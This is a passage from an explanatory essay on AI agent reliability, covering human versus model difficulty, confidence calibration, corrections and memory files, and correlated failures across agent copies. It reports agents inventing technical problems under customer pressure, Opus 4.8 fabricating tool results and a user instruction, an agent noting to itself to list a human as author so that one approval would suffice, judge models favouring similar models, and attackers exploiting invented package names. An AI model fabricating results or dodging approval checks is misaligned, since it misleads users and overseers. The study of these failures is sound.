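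Sol's much lower score of 0.12 mainly reflects its higher accuracy. Given how often Sol and the people succeeded, their error consistency couldn't have exceeded about 0.26, so Sol's score was almost half the maximum possible. Although Sol's errors were less like people's than the other model's were, Sol also failed less often on puzzles people could solve.

The second study found failures of the kind that Schneier and Sanders had in mind. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Solvers receive seven letters and list as many words as they can, always including one required letter. Tuck and Verma tested seven models with different settings, 39 combinations in all, and compared them with results from 10,000 people per puzzle. Words that people missed were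 harder for the models too, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But the models nearly always missed certain words that most people found:

| Word | People who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91% | 94% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| illicit | 84% | 98% |

These are among the most extreme cases, and the comparison favours people. The *Times* offers its solvers optional hints, such as how many words remain for each starting letter, while the models weren't told how many words to look for. The miss rates also mostly reflect the results of small Qwen3 models, which were used in 30 of the 39 combinations. The best of these models found only 23% of all the words.

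Stronger models also missed "data". The word was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 combinations made 195 attempts at it, and with a miss rate of 94%, the models found it in only 12. Even if all 12 came from the nine combinations that used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5-mini, those two models together would still have missed it in 73% of their attempts. At their best settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 57% of all the words and GPT-5-mini found 68%.

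### Why difficulty differs

One common explanation for odd failures with words is that models read tokens instead of letters. A person reading "refund" sees six letters, but a model may receive the whole word as a single token, represented by a number that doesn't show its spelling. The model must have learned from other text which letters the word contains. Spelling can therefore be hard for a model that can easily explain what a refund is.

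Tokens don't seem to explain the missing words in the Spelling Bee, though. The models could identify which letters a word used, since none of the final lists in Tuck and Verma's study contained a word with a forbidden letter. Their problem was coming up with the words. For the Qwen3 models, the number of tokens in a word also didn't help predict whether they would miss it, once Tuck and Verma accounted for its length.

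Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour common patterns of letters and so rarely produce words with unusual ones, such as the alternating letters in "papa". In ordinary text, the surrounding sentence makes such a word likely, but a list of seven letters has no such context. The study didn't test this explanation. Longer words also reduced success more for models than for people. Human success was 1.3 times as high on four-letter words as on words with seven or more letters, but for models the ratio ranged from 1.5 to more than 70.

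Rarity makes tasks harder for people too, which helps explain why some tasks are hard for both people and models. In the Dutch study, both did better when the answer was a common word in news text. Human and model difficulty should differ most for things that are familiar in life but rare in writing, or the reverse. An airline's clerks may handle an unusual type of voucher every day without anyone writing about it online. The airline's AI agent would then have little information about the voucher, but could recite an international treaty on lost luggage that few clerks have read.

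Other differences come from human limits that models don't share. A medical student may miss a question because she has forgotten a fact she read two years earlier, which would help explain why nearly all the models solved most of the students' hardest questions. People also take a long time over work that is tedious but simple. A clerk would need all day to compare 400 bookings with a fare table, though no single comparison is hard. METR notes that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go.

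Models also appear to represent the two kinds of difficulty separately. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, recorded models' internal activity after they had read a maths problem but before they had written anything. The researchers trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to estimate from this activity how hard students had found the problem and how often the model would solve it. The probes estimated student difficulty more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success (0.40 to 0.64).

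When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, and the correlation between how hard problems were for it and how hard they were for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. It still wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A supervisor might mistake a long chain of reasoning for a sign that the model is struggling. Longer output did go with lower success overall, but some of the extra length only meant that a person would have found the problem hard.

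### Does an agent's confidence mark its failures?

If human difficulty is only a rough guide to where an agent will fail, a supervisor might ask the agent how sure it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* showed that agents can be inconsistent across repeated runs. It also had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task, and scored these ratings for calibration and discrimination.

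For calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, they sorted tasks into groups by confidence and found the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate:

calibration = 1 − average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each group

Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen task it passed than on a randomly chosen task it failed. As with the scores for Advani's model judges, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

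An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose agents C and D both pass 80% of their tasks. C always says it is 80% sure, while D says it is 99% sure when it has passed and 98% sure when it has failed.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 98.8% |
| Calibration | 1 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent C's stated confidence matches its overall success rate, but it doesn't show which requests need checking. Agent D is far too confident, yet the airline could catch every failure by reviewing the cases where its confidence is below 98.5%. Discrimination matters more than calibration for choosing which cases to send to a person.

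Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent that always claims to be 90% sure becomes better calibrated as its success rate rises from 60% to 90%, even if it gets no better at telling which tasks it will fail. Some of the gain in calibration may have come this way.

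Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look overconfident, because an agent that solves a task and confidently says so will be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Removing the τ-bench tasks with known errors improved calibration more clearly than it improved most of the study's other measures.

A supervisor learns even less from a model's opinion of how hard a question is. Li and colleagues had models rate the difficulty of exam questions, then checked whether each model gave higher ratings to the questions it had got wrong. The average discrimination was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the best score, 0.67. This isn't a direct test of self-knowledge, since the models were rating difficulty for students and could see the correct answer. But it is a reason not to ask a model "Is this a hard case?" in place of "Are you likely to get this wrong?"

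Models' estimates of a problem's difficulty can be badly wrong when the problem contains a distraction. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The passage reduced accuracy from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason before answering lost about as much accuracy as those that don't.

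In separate conversations, the models had rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu divided the results into four groups using each model's ratings of the original problems.

| Model's own rating | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 |
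| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 |

Even without the passage, models failed a third of the problems they had rated easiest. Their ratings identified the problems that were hardest for them but didn't distinguish between the two easier groups. The passage did the most harm on the problems the models had rated easiest, which a supervisor relying on those ratings would be least likely to check.

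Part of this pattern arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when someone adds a distraction. Such cases made up 42% of the hardest group and 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu excluded them, the link between rated difficulty and harm became weaker and less certain. When he also excluded problems that a model solved less than half the time, the link was no longer statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that a low difficulty rating gives no protection against distractions. This matters for customer service because passengers rarely send only the relevant facts. Someone who wants a refund may first describe the wedding she missed, the hotel she booked and a flight she took last year.

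The wrong answers also looked much like the right ones. Models explained their answers about as often with the passage as without it, and their conclusions followed from their stated reasoning in 85% of cases with it and 86% without it. A reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning would therefore miss most of these errors.

A model's internal activity may eventually give a better warning. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on maths problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probes had a discrimination of 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length, although a more complex probe recovered most of the loss. A company needs access to a model's internal activity to use this method, and developers of the leading commercial models don't normally provide it.

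### Experts and easy steps

It is normal for human experts to fail at easy steps too. Swain and Guttmann's general error estimate covers ordinary steps that a trained operator knows how to do, and a surgeon who can repair a heart may still leave a sponge behind. Agents differ from people in what causes these errors. An expert's slips tend to come with fatigue, boredom or interruption, which a manager can notice, but a manager has little reason to suspect that 37 irrelevant words or an unusual spelling will cause trouble for an agent.

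Experts are often overconfident too. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how often they are right on hard questions, but may underestimate it on easy ones. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception, probably because they make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. An agent that reports 90% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time isn't unusual by human standards.

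People often leave a puzzle blank when they can't solve it, which makes the failure easy to spot. On the Dutch puzzles, the more accurate of the two people who attempted the whole test failed 78 and left 47 of those (60%) blank. In a comparable run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 25 puzzles and gave no answer to seven of them, but only because it ran out of room while going over the same candidates. Its other 18 failures were wrong words, most of which fitted one or two of the three clues. The comparison is a little unfair to Sol, because its instructions asked for a word and didn't suggest that it could leave the answer blank.

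## Do deployed agents learn from their mistakes?

Suppose the airline's agent refuses to refund a voucher, and a supervisor tells it that this kind of voucher is refundable. A human clerk who was told this would probably get the next such voucher right. The agent may handle the rest of this passenger's case correctly, but how it treats the next passenger depends on what the harness saved.

A correction can work on four timescales, and it can get lost on each of them.

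| Timescale | What is stored | What the model reads back | How the correction gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | The correction, in the context | Everything still in the context | The model doesn't act on it, or the harness shortens the context |
| Next run, no memory | Nothing | Nothing | The run ends |
| Next run, with a memory file | A note | The notes that the harness or the agent loads | The agent never writes the note, never opens it, or writes something false |
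| After an update | New weights or new instructions | New instructions appear in the context, while new weights act without being read | The developer never hears of the mistake, or the update causes another |

### Corrections within a run

Once the supervisor types a correction, it stays in the model's context for every later step. Correcting the model this way often works. In several cases from Anthropic's review of 886 uses of Mythos 5, the model admitted its mistake as soon as the user objected.

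Admitting one mistake doesn't prevent the next. In one of those cases, the model was investigating a faulty software release and passed on another agent's claim about an error without checking the times. The user objected and the model conceded. Later in the same review, it said this was the third time the user's doubts had "caught something real". Anthropic lists "Correction fails" among the recurring patterns in the 886 uses, meaning that the behaviour recurred even though the correction was available in a memory file or in repeated feedback.

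Mistakes that nobody corrects also stay in the context, where they can lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

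A constant error rate would hardly produce such a rapid decline. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error is:

ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

For a *p* of 0.99, this gives 69 steps. Accuracy must therefore have fallen along the way, and Sinha and colleagues confirmed that it did. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't count against every later turn.

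Models tend to do worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains. To separate this from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the record of previous turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, so length alone had little effect on them, but errors in the record still reduced their accuracy. The researchers attribute this to models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

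By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their training rewards correct answers, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. This part of the study covered only one family of models and one kind of arithmetic, so other reasoning models may still be affected. For models that don't reason first, deleting the old turns reduced the problem, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

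Sinha and colleagues contrast models, whose errors make further errors more likely, with people, who typically get better at a task with practice. The models are more like people under stress. Under Swain and Guttmann's doubling rule, each failure also raises the chance of another, though the cause is pressure on the operator.

In Sinha's experiment, nothing marked the wrong answers as wrong. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) came closer to testing a correction. The researchers had GPT-4o act as a bank's customer service agent and told it to help with billing, but gave it no permitted way to do so. The instructions also ruled out honest alternatives, such as stepping out of its role, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Under this pressure, the agent began to invent technical problems, such as a slow "hand-off" to a billing module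 that didn't exist. The researchers then added the customer's real balance to the context at different points in the conversation.

| Instructions | Turns with inventions before the data arrived | What the agent did with the data | Turns with inventions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | Used it | 0 |
| Strict | 1 | Acknowledged it but still claimed system problems | 2 |
| Strict | 3 | Ignored it | 5 |
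| Strict | 6 | Ignored it | 8 |
| Stricter | 2 | Ignored it | 12 |
| Stricter | 5 | Ignored it | 14 |

The pattern suggests that correct data helps only before an agent has committed to a false story. But each row is a single conversation, and the data the agent ignored arrived later than the data it used, so the length of the conversation may have contributed. The stricter instructions also forbade the agent to retract earlier claims, so it was partly following instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and isn't a reasoning model. Neither study shows how a current reasoning agent responds to a clear correction under ordinary instructions.

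There is some evidence that newer agents use feedback well within a run. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* describes a test by an Anthropic engineer in which agents spent up to eight hours trying to improve the training of a small AI model. Fable 5 improved it about six times as much as Opus 4.7, which found a small gain early and then kept making minor adjustments. Fable 5 tried larger changes and persisted after setbacks. But these agents could measure the result of every experiment, and a separate agent checked their work. A customer service agent seldom gets feedback that quickly.

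If an agent has gone badly wrong, it may be better to start a new run with the correction in the opening instructions than to keep correcting it in the old one. The new context then contains the correction without the long record of failed attempts.

An agent can also lose a correction during a run. A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so many harnesses replace the older part of a long context with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out the rule about vouchers, the agent may refuse the next one even though it was already corrected. Researchers usually judge compaction by whether the model behaves much as it would with the full text. That is a reasonable test, but a method could pass it on average and still drop a correction the agent needs.

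### The cost of starting afresh

An agent may promise to remember a correction, but unless somebody saves it, no later run will read the promise.

An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of tasks and never improves. A new clerk starts with an error rate of 20% and improves with practice, so that her chance of an error on task number *n* is:

0.20 × *n*^−0.4

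Psychologists often describe practice with curves of this shape, in which improvement is fast at first and then slows down. The expected numbers of errors are:

| Tasks | Agent | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 101–200 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 201–1,000 | 40 | 13.0 |

The clerk and the agent make the same number of errors in their first 100 tasks, but the clerk improves. She makes more than a fifth of her errors in the first ten tasks, and her error rate falls to the agent's 5% by task 32. In the second hundred tasks, she makes about half as many errors as the agent. The average from the first 100 tasks therefore predicts the agent's later error rate well but overestimates the clerk's.

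How long the clerk takes to match the agent depends heavily on their initial error rates. If the agent's constant error rate were 1%, the clerk would need about 1,800 tasks. An agent that never learns can still be the better worker for a long time, especially in a job people tend to leave after a year.

### Notes for the next run

Developers try to give agents experience by letting them keep notes in a memory file, a text that an agent writes during one run and can read in another. A lesson from one run can affect a later run only if the agent writes it down and reads the note during the later run.

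In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from experience. Their agents worked through sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which has cryptic labels and lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other goods. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it benefits from remembering what the labels mean and which units the prices are in.

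A high score could simply reflect a capable model, so the researchers also ran each agent on every problem without its earlier experience. They then calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

With experience, the best system gained about 25% of the points it had missed without it. For example, an agent that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 gains 15 of a possible 60 points. The table compares ways of carrying experience forward for three of the models.

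| Model | Full record kept in the context | Notes written by the model | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code: 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0: 20.2%; Codex: 14.6%; ACE: 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested |

Mem0 automatically picks out memories and retrieves those that seem relevant. ACE keeps a list of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are programming harnesses that use compaction.

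Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than systems designed to manage memory. The table only partly supports this. Mem0 gained as much as the full record did with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with notes than with the full record, although the margins of error are wide. The case against ACE is clearer, since it cost the most of any system and gained little. The short test sequences also gave the full record an advantage it would lose in a real job. They contained only tens of problems, while an airline's agent handles thousands of passengers, whose cases would soon exceed what a model can read at once, making some selection unavoidable.

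Experience sometimes made the agents worse. Halfway through the database questions, the researchers renamed tables and changed the format of some columns, so part of what an agent had learned became false. Agents often kept relying on early conclusions even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In a sequence about medical studies, they learned almost nothing and seemed to be misled by coincidences in the data. An airline's agent would face a similar problem if the airline changed its refund rules, because the agent's notes on the old rules may now be wrong.

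These results date from June 2026 and don't include Fable 5. Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, ran that model on the same benchmark's database questions, according to besthub.dev's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough*. Each question had its own session, and the agents shared only a folder of files. The test compared how far three models got through five steps: recording a failure, investigating it, verifying the explanation, turning it into a general rule, and consulting that rule later.

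Sonnet 4.6 mostly stopped at the first step. It stored failures and unverified guesses but rarely looked at them again. Opus 4.7 wrote a more useful reference document and marked what it was unsure of, such as whether a price might be in cents. According to besthub.dev's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*, Opus verified 7% to 33% of the items, with a median of about 17%. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 completed all five steps and verified up to 73% (22 of 30).

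This is a real change in behaviour, but the percentages count verified items and don't show how many later questions the agent got right. They also compare Fable 5's best result with Opus's whole range. Anthropic has also reported that a memory file improved Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

Sonnet 4.6 rarely opened its own notes in one test, but it had the highest gain of any system in the study by Asawa and colleagues, where the harness put its past experience directly into the context. It could evidently use that experience once it was there. Its weakness was in deciding what to write down and when to look it up, and a harness can partly take over those decisions.

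Stronger models can also fail to check their notes in time, much as a person might forget to check a manual. In another case from Anthropic's review, a user asked Mythos 5 to improve a website. The model built its own screenshot tool, even though the tool could have taken control of the user's browser during a video meeting. It found a note in its memory on the user's preferred method only later, and that method worked on the first try.

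A false or harmful note may be worse than a forgotten one, because it can make an agent repeat a bad decision in later sessions. Anthropic describes a case in which a software change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. In an earlier session, the agent had saved an instruction to itself to record a human as the author, which would reduce the requirement to one approval. It followed this instruction in the new session until a permission check stopped it. Opus 4.1's notes in the AI Village similarly caused repeated errors by preserving another agent's false claim about a charity.

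Some mistakes never reach the file because the agent doesn't know it made them. An agent that falsely reports a refund, believing it has issued one, has no failure to record and so can't learn from it. Someone who can see the payment system has to tell the agent about the mistake.

### One repair for every copy

A company can also change the agent itself. It can rewrite the instructions that the harness puts into every context, or the model's developer can train the model further and release new weights. All copies that use the new instructions or weights change at the same time.

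Before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. New instructions in Anthropic's own app largely fixed this, and the company planned to address it in training for later models. Data Science Dojo adds that instructions worked less well on one pattern of responses, which would need the change in training. Instructions are quick to change, but a business that runs the same model under its own instructions doesn't get the fix.

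The advantage over people can be large. Suppose an airline employs 100 new clerks who follow the learning curve above. In their first 100 tasks each, the clerks make about 507 errors in total, and 100 copies of the agent make 500. Engineers then find and remove a fault that causes half of the agent's errors. In their next 100 tasks each, the copies make 250 errors in total, and the clerks, who each had to learn separately, make about 272. When a clerk leaves, her replacement starts with an error rate of 20%, while a new copy of the agent starts at 2.5%.

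This calculation assumes that half the errors have one cause and that the repair does no harm, and neither is certain. As Mythos 5's results with missing tools showed, a newer model can do worse on a particular task, so companies need to retest the old cases after each change. The developer also has to hear about the fault. When a passenger corrects the agent, the correction reaches only the copy in that conversation unless somebody collects it.

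Some researchers want agents to change their own weights as they work. benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) reports that a team has presented an open language model that can analyse its errors and modify its own parameters. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, a company founded by two researchers who want agents to learn continuously from experience. A long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages a model's earlier abilities, though Sutton calls it "totally curable".

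If this succeeds, agents would learn more like clerks do, but the airline might lose part of the advantage of identical copies. Copies that learned from different passengers would come to behave differently, so engineers would have to test them separately. A lesson learned by one copy wouldn't automatically reach the others.

### People who don't learn either

The clerk's curve depends on her finding out about her errors. Many people don't, or find out too late to connect the result with what they did. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of their actions, with radiologists, who get little information about the diagnoses they miss. A refund clerk whose mistakes surface three months later in another department may repeat them for years. Faster feedback would help her, but it would help an agent only if the harness or a developer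 saved the result.

Patients with severe amnesia seem to be the closest human match for an agent without memory, since they can fail to recognize a doctor they see every morning. But they can still learn skills. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, could form almost no new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors as he practiced over three days, although he didn't remember having done the task before.

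Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, got better at a tracing task with practice, even though he couldn't remember practising. An agent with a memory file is in almost the opposite position. It can read an exact account of yesterday's mistake, but making the mistake did not change the underlying model. Telling Molaison about his earlier attempts would have done little to improve his tracing, but an agent can improve only by using such an account until someone changes its weights or instructions.

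## Why do many copies of an agent make the same mistake?

Sometimes every copy of an agent fails at a task in the same way, while on other tasks the copies disagree. Both can happen because copies with the same weights and instructions have the same probability, *p*, of succeeding at a given task, and *p* differs from task to task. Where *p* is near 0.5, about half the copies pass and half fail, so an agent may approve a refund on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Where *p* is near 0, almost every copy fails, even though each works without seeing what the others did.

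### A thousand copies on one task

How often copies fail together depends on how much *p* varies between tasks. The correlation ρ (rho) measures this:

ρ = Var(*p*) ÷ (*m*(1 − *m*))

Here *m* is the agent's mean accuracy over all tasks, and Var(*p*) is the variance of *p*, the average squared distance between *p* and *m*. Dividing by *m*(1 − *m*), the largest variance possible with that mean, keeps ρ between 0 and 1. ρ equals the correlation between the results of two copies given the same randomly chosen task.

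Agent A always passes the same 80% of its tasks, so its *p* has a variance of 0.16 and its ρ is 0.16 ÷ 0.16, or 1. Agent B has an 80% chance of passing every task, so its *p* never varies and its ρ is 0. The table also includes agent E, which always passes the same 60% of its tasks and has an even chance of passing each of the other 40%. Suppose an airline runs 1,000 copies of each agent on one randomly chosen task.

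| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| ρ | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Copies that fail | All 1,000 (20% chance) or none | Almost always 160 to 240 | About 500 (40% chance) or none |
| Chance that a second copy fails if the first has failed | 100% | 20% | 50% |

All three agents average 200 failures per task. Agent B produces about 200 every time, so the airline can plan for them, while agent A usually produces none and then suddenly produces a thousand.

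The last row of the table follows from ρ:

chance that a second copy fails if the first has failed = (1 − *m*) + ρ*m*

A real agent's ρ can be calculated from its accuracy and outcome consistency. GPT-5.5's results on Princeton's airline tasks, corrected for the small number of runs, give a ρ of about 0.6. If one copy fails one of these tasks, a second copy has about a 68% chance of failing it too, compared with 20.5% on a task picked at random. The estimate is rough because there are only 26 tasks.

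Passengers send different requests, so copies fail together when those requests share a feature that causes trouble, such as one type of voucher. Because ρ counts only passes and failures, it doesn't show whether two copies that fail the same task make the same mistake, which matters a great deal for some purposes.

### Invented packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code they download from public collections such as PyPI for Python. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models to see how often this happens. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models didn't exist. The models produced 205,474 different invented names.

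A model given the same prompt repeatedly can invent the same package name each time. Researchers took 500 prompts that had already led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. Socket, a software security company, reports that 43% of the invented names came back all ten times and that 58% in total came back more than once. Most names therefore came back either every time or once at most. The researchers chose prompts that had gone wrong before, so the 43% doesn't show how often models repeat themselves in general.

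An attacker can ask the same model the same questions, note which package names it repeatedly invents, and publish malicious code under one of them. The attacker never has to contact the victims, because their own copies of the model will recommend the package. Once the package is published, checking that the name exists no longer protects anyone. Before this study, the security researcher Bar Lanyado had published an empty package under the invented name "huggingface-cli". It drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems account for some downloads of any package.

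Attackers already exploit people's shared mistakes in a similar way. In typosquatting, they register a misspelling of a popular package's name and wait for programmers to make that typo. Typos are easier to defend against than names invented by a model, because they stay close to the real name and anyone who knows the keyboard can guess the likely ones. Defenders have to run the model to find out which names it will invent.

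### One fault for every user

In late May 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, began to report that Claude Opus 4.8 was announcing results for tool calls that had returned nothing. yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent user's collection of these reports, identifies a common trigger. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. When one failed, the harness cancelled the rest, and the model received empty results or a cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 sometimes made up the output it would have expected, such as a passed test. In one report, it also made up an instruction from the user.

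The failure seems to have needed both the new weights and the harness's existing way of handling errors, a combination that every user of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had. An earlier GitHub report describes the same cancellations with Opus 4.5, but the only problem it mentions is that the model had to reread files and repeat its calls. Users also said that the fabrications were rare or absent with Opus 4.7. The invented results in Gurram's experiments similarly needed both a model that kept writing and a harness that let it.

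Anthropic changed the harness within days. Its release notes, *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*, list as a smaller improvement that a failed system command no longer cancels the other calls in its batch, but they don't mention fabricated results. *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) cites reports from June 12 on a later version. In one, the model claimed to have published a software release, but the logs showed no matching tool call. Cancelled batches were therefore probably not the only trigger. In an earlier case, the model quoted a flight at $891 per person before its search returned a price of about $645.

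Like other anecdotes, these reports can't provide an error rate. They are better evidence that unrelated users met the same failure under similar conditions.

Copies of an agent can share a weakness and still fail in different ways. *Better Models*, a programmer's account of two days of tests, describes a harness called Pi whose file-editing tool accepts an old text and a new text. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 often got both texts right but added a field that the tool didn't have, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". Older Claude models didn't do this. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's continuations failed this way, but the name of the extra field kept changing. The programmer guesses that the models were trained in a harness like Claude Code, whose editing tool has one optional extra field and silently ignores unknown ones, and so learned to expect an extra field but not a particular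 name for it. A setting that blocks undefined fields removed the problem in these tests.

Pi's failure is less of a problem than the invented packages. The tool rejects the faulty edit, and the model usually succeeds when it tries again. Attackers also can't prepare to exploit the invented name, because it changes every time.

A shared fault may also lie outside the model. In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code made the model forgetful and repetitive for people who returned to an old session. Anthropic says the change that caused the bug had passed several human and automated reviews, and that engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When they later gave two of their models the faulty code and the related code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. A model may therefore catch a bug that a model with different weights misses, even when both come from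 the same developer.

Two driverless Waymo cars made the same mistake in Phoenix in December 2023, although no language model was driving them. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle when the first car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later the second car hit the same pickup. According to the recall report that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator in February 2024, the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. The recall covered 444 vehicles because they all ran the faulty software, although only two had met a pickup towed that way. Waymo had already updated the whole fleet by mid-January.

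Two human drivers might both misjudge a backwards pickup, but a second collision minutes after the first would be a remarkable coincidence. For the Waymo cars, a second collision was close to what one should expect once the first car had failed. The other 442 vehicles had never hit a backwards pickup either, but that was not evidence that they could handle one.

### Do different models fail differently?

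An airline might try to avoid shared failures by having one company's model issue refunds and another's check them. The check will catch fewer errors if both models make the same mistakes, and several studies suggest they often do.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions and of 349 models to 12,032 others.

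| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Even after accounting for these connections, pairs of more accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

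Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors because question writers include wrong options that look right, and these attract people as well as models. The study has no human answers, so it can't show that models agree on errors more than students would. Mistakes in the answer keys may also add to the measured agreement. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve.

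Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted it to count agreement only to the extent that two models favour the same option, using the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. Wrong answer keys can also distort this method's results, because they make models look less accurate than they are and their agreement more surprising than it is.

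Goel and colleagues then tested how similarity affects a model's judgments of other models. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the official solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of bias, which arises because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct.

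Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing between fixed options is unlike an agent's usual work. Tests for invented software packages avoid the second problem, because a model can write any package name and the name either exists or doesn't. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a 2026 replication of the study by Spracklen and colleagues, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. OpenSSF (2026), a software security foundation that hosted a talk on the work, reports that the rate of invented packages ranged from 4.62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.10% for GPT-5.4-mini. All five rates were higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the original study.

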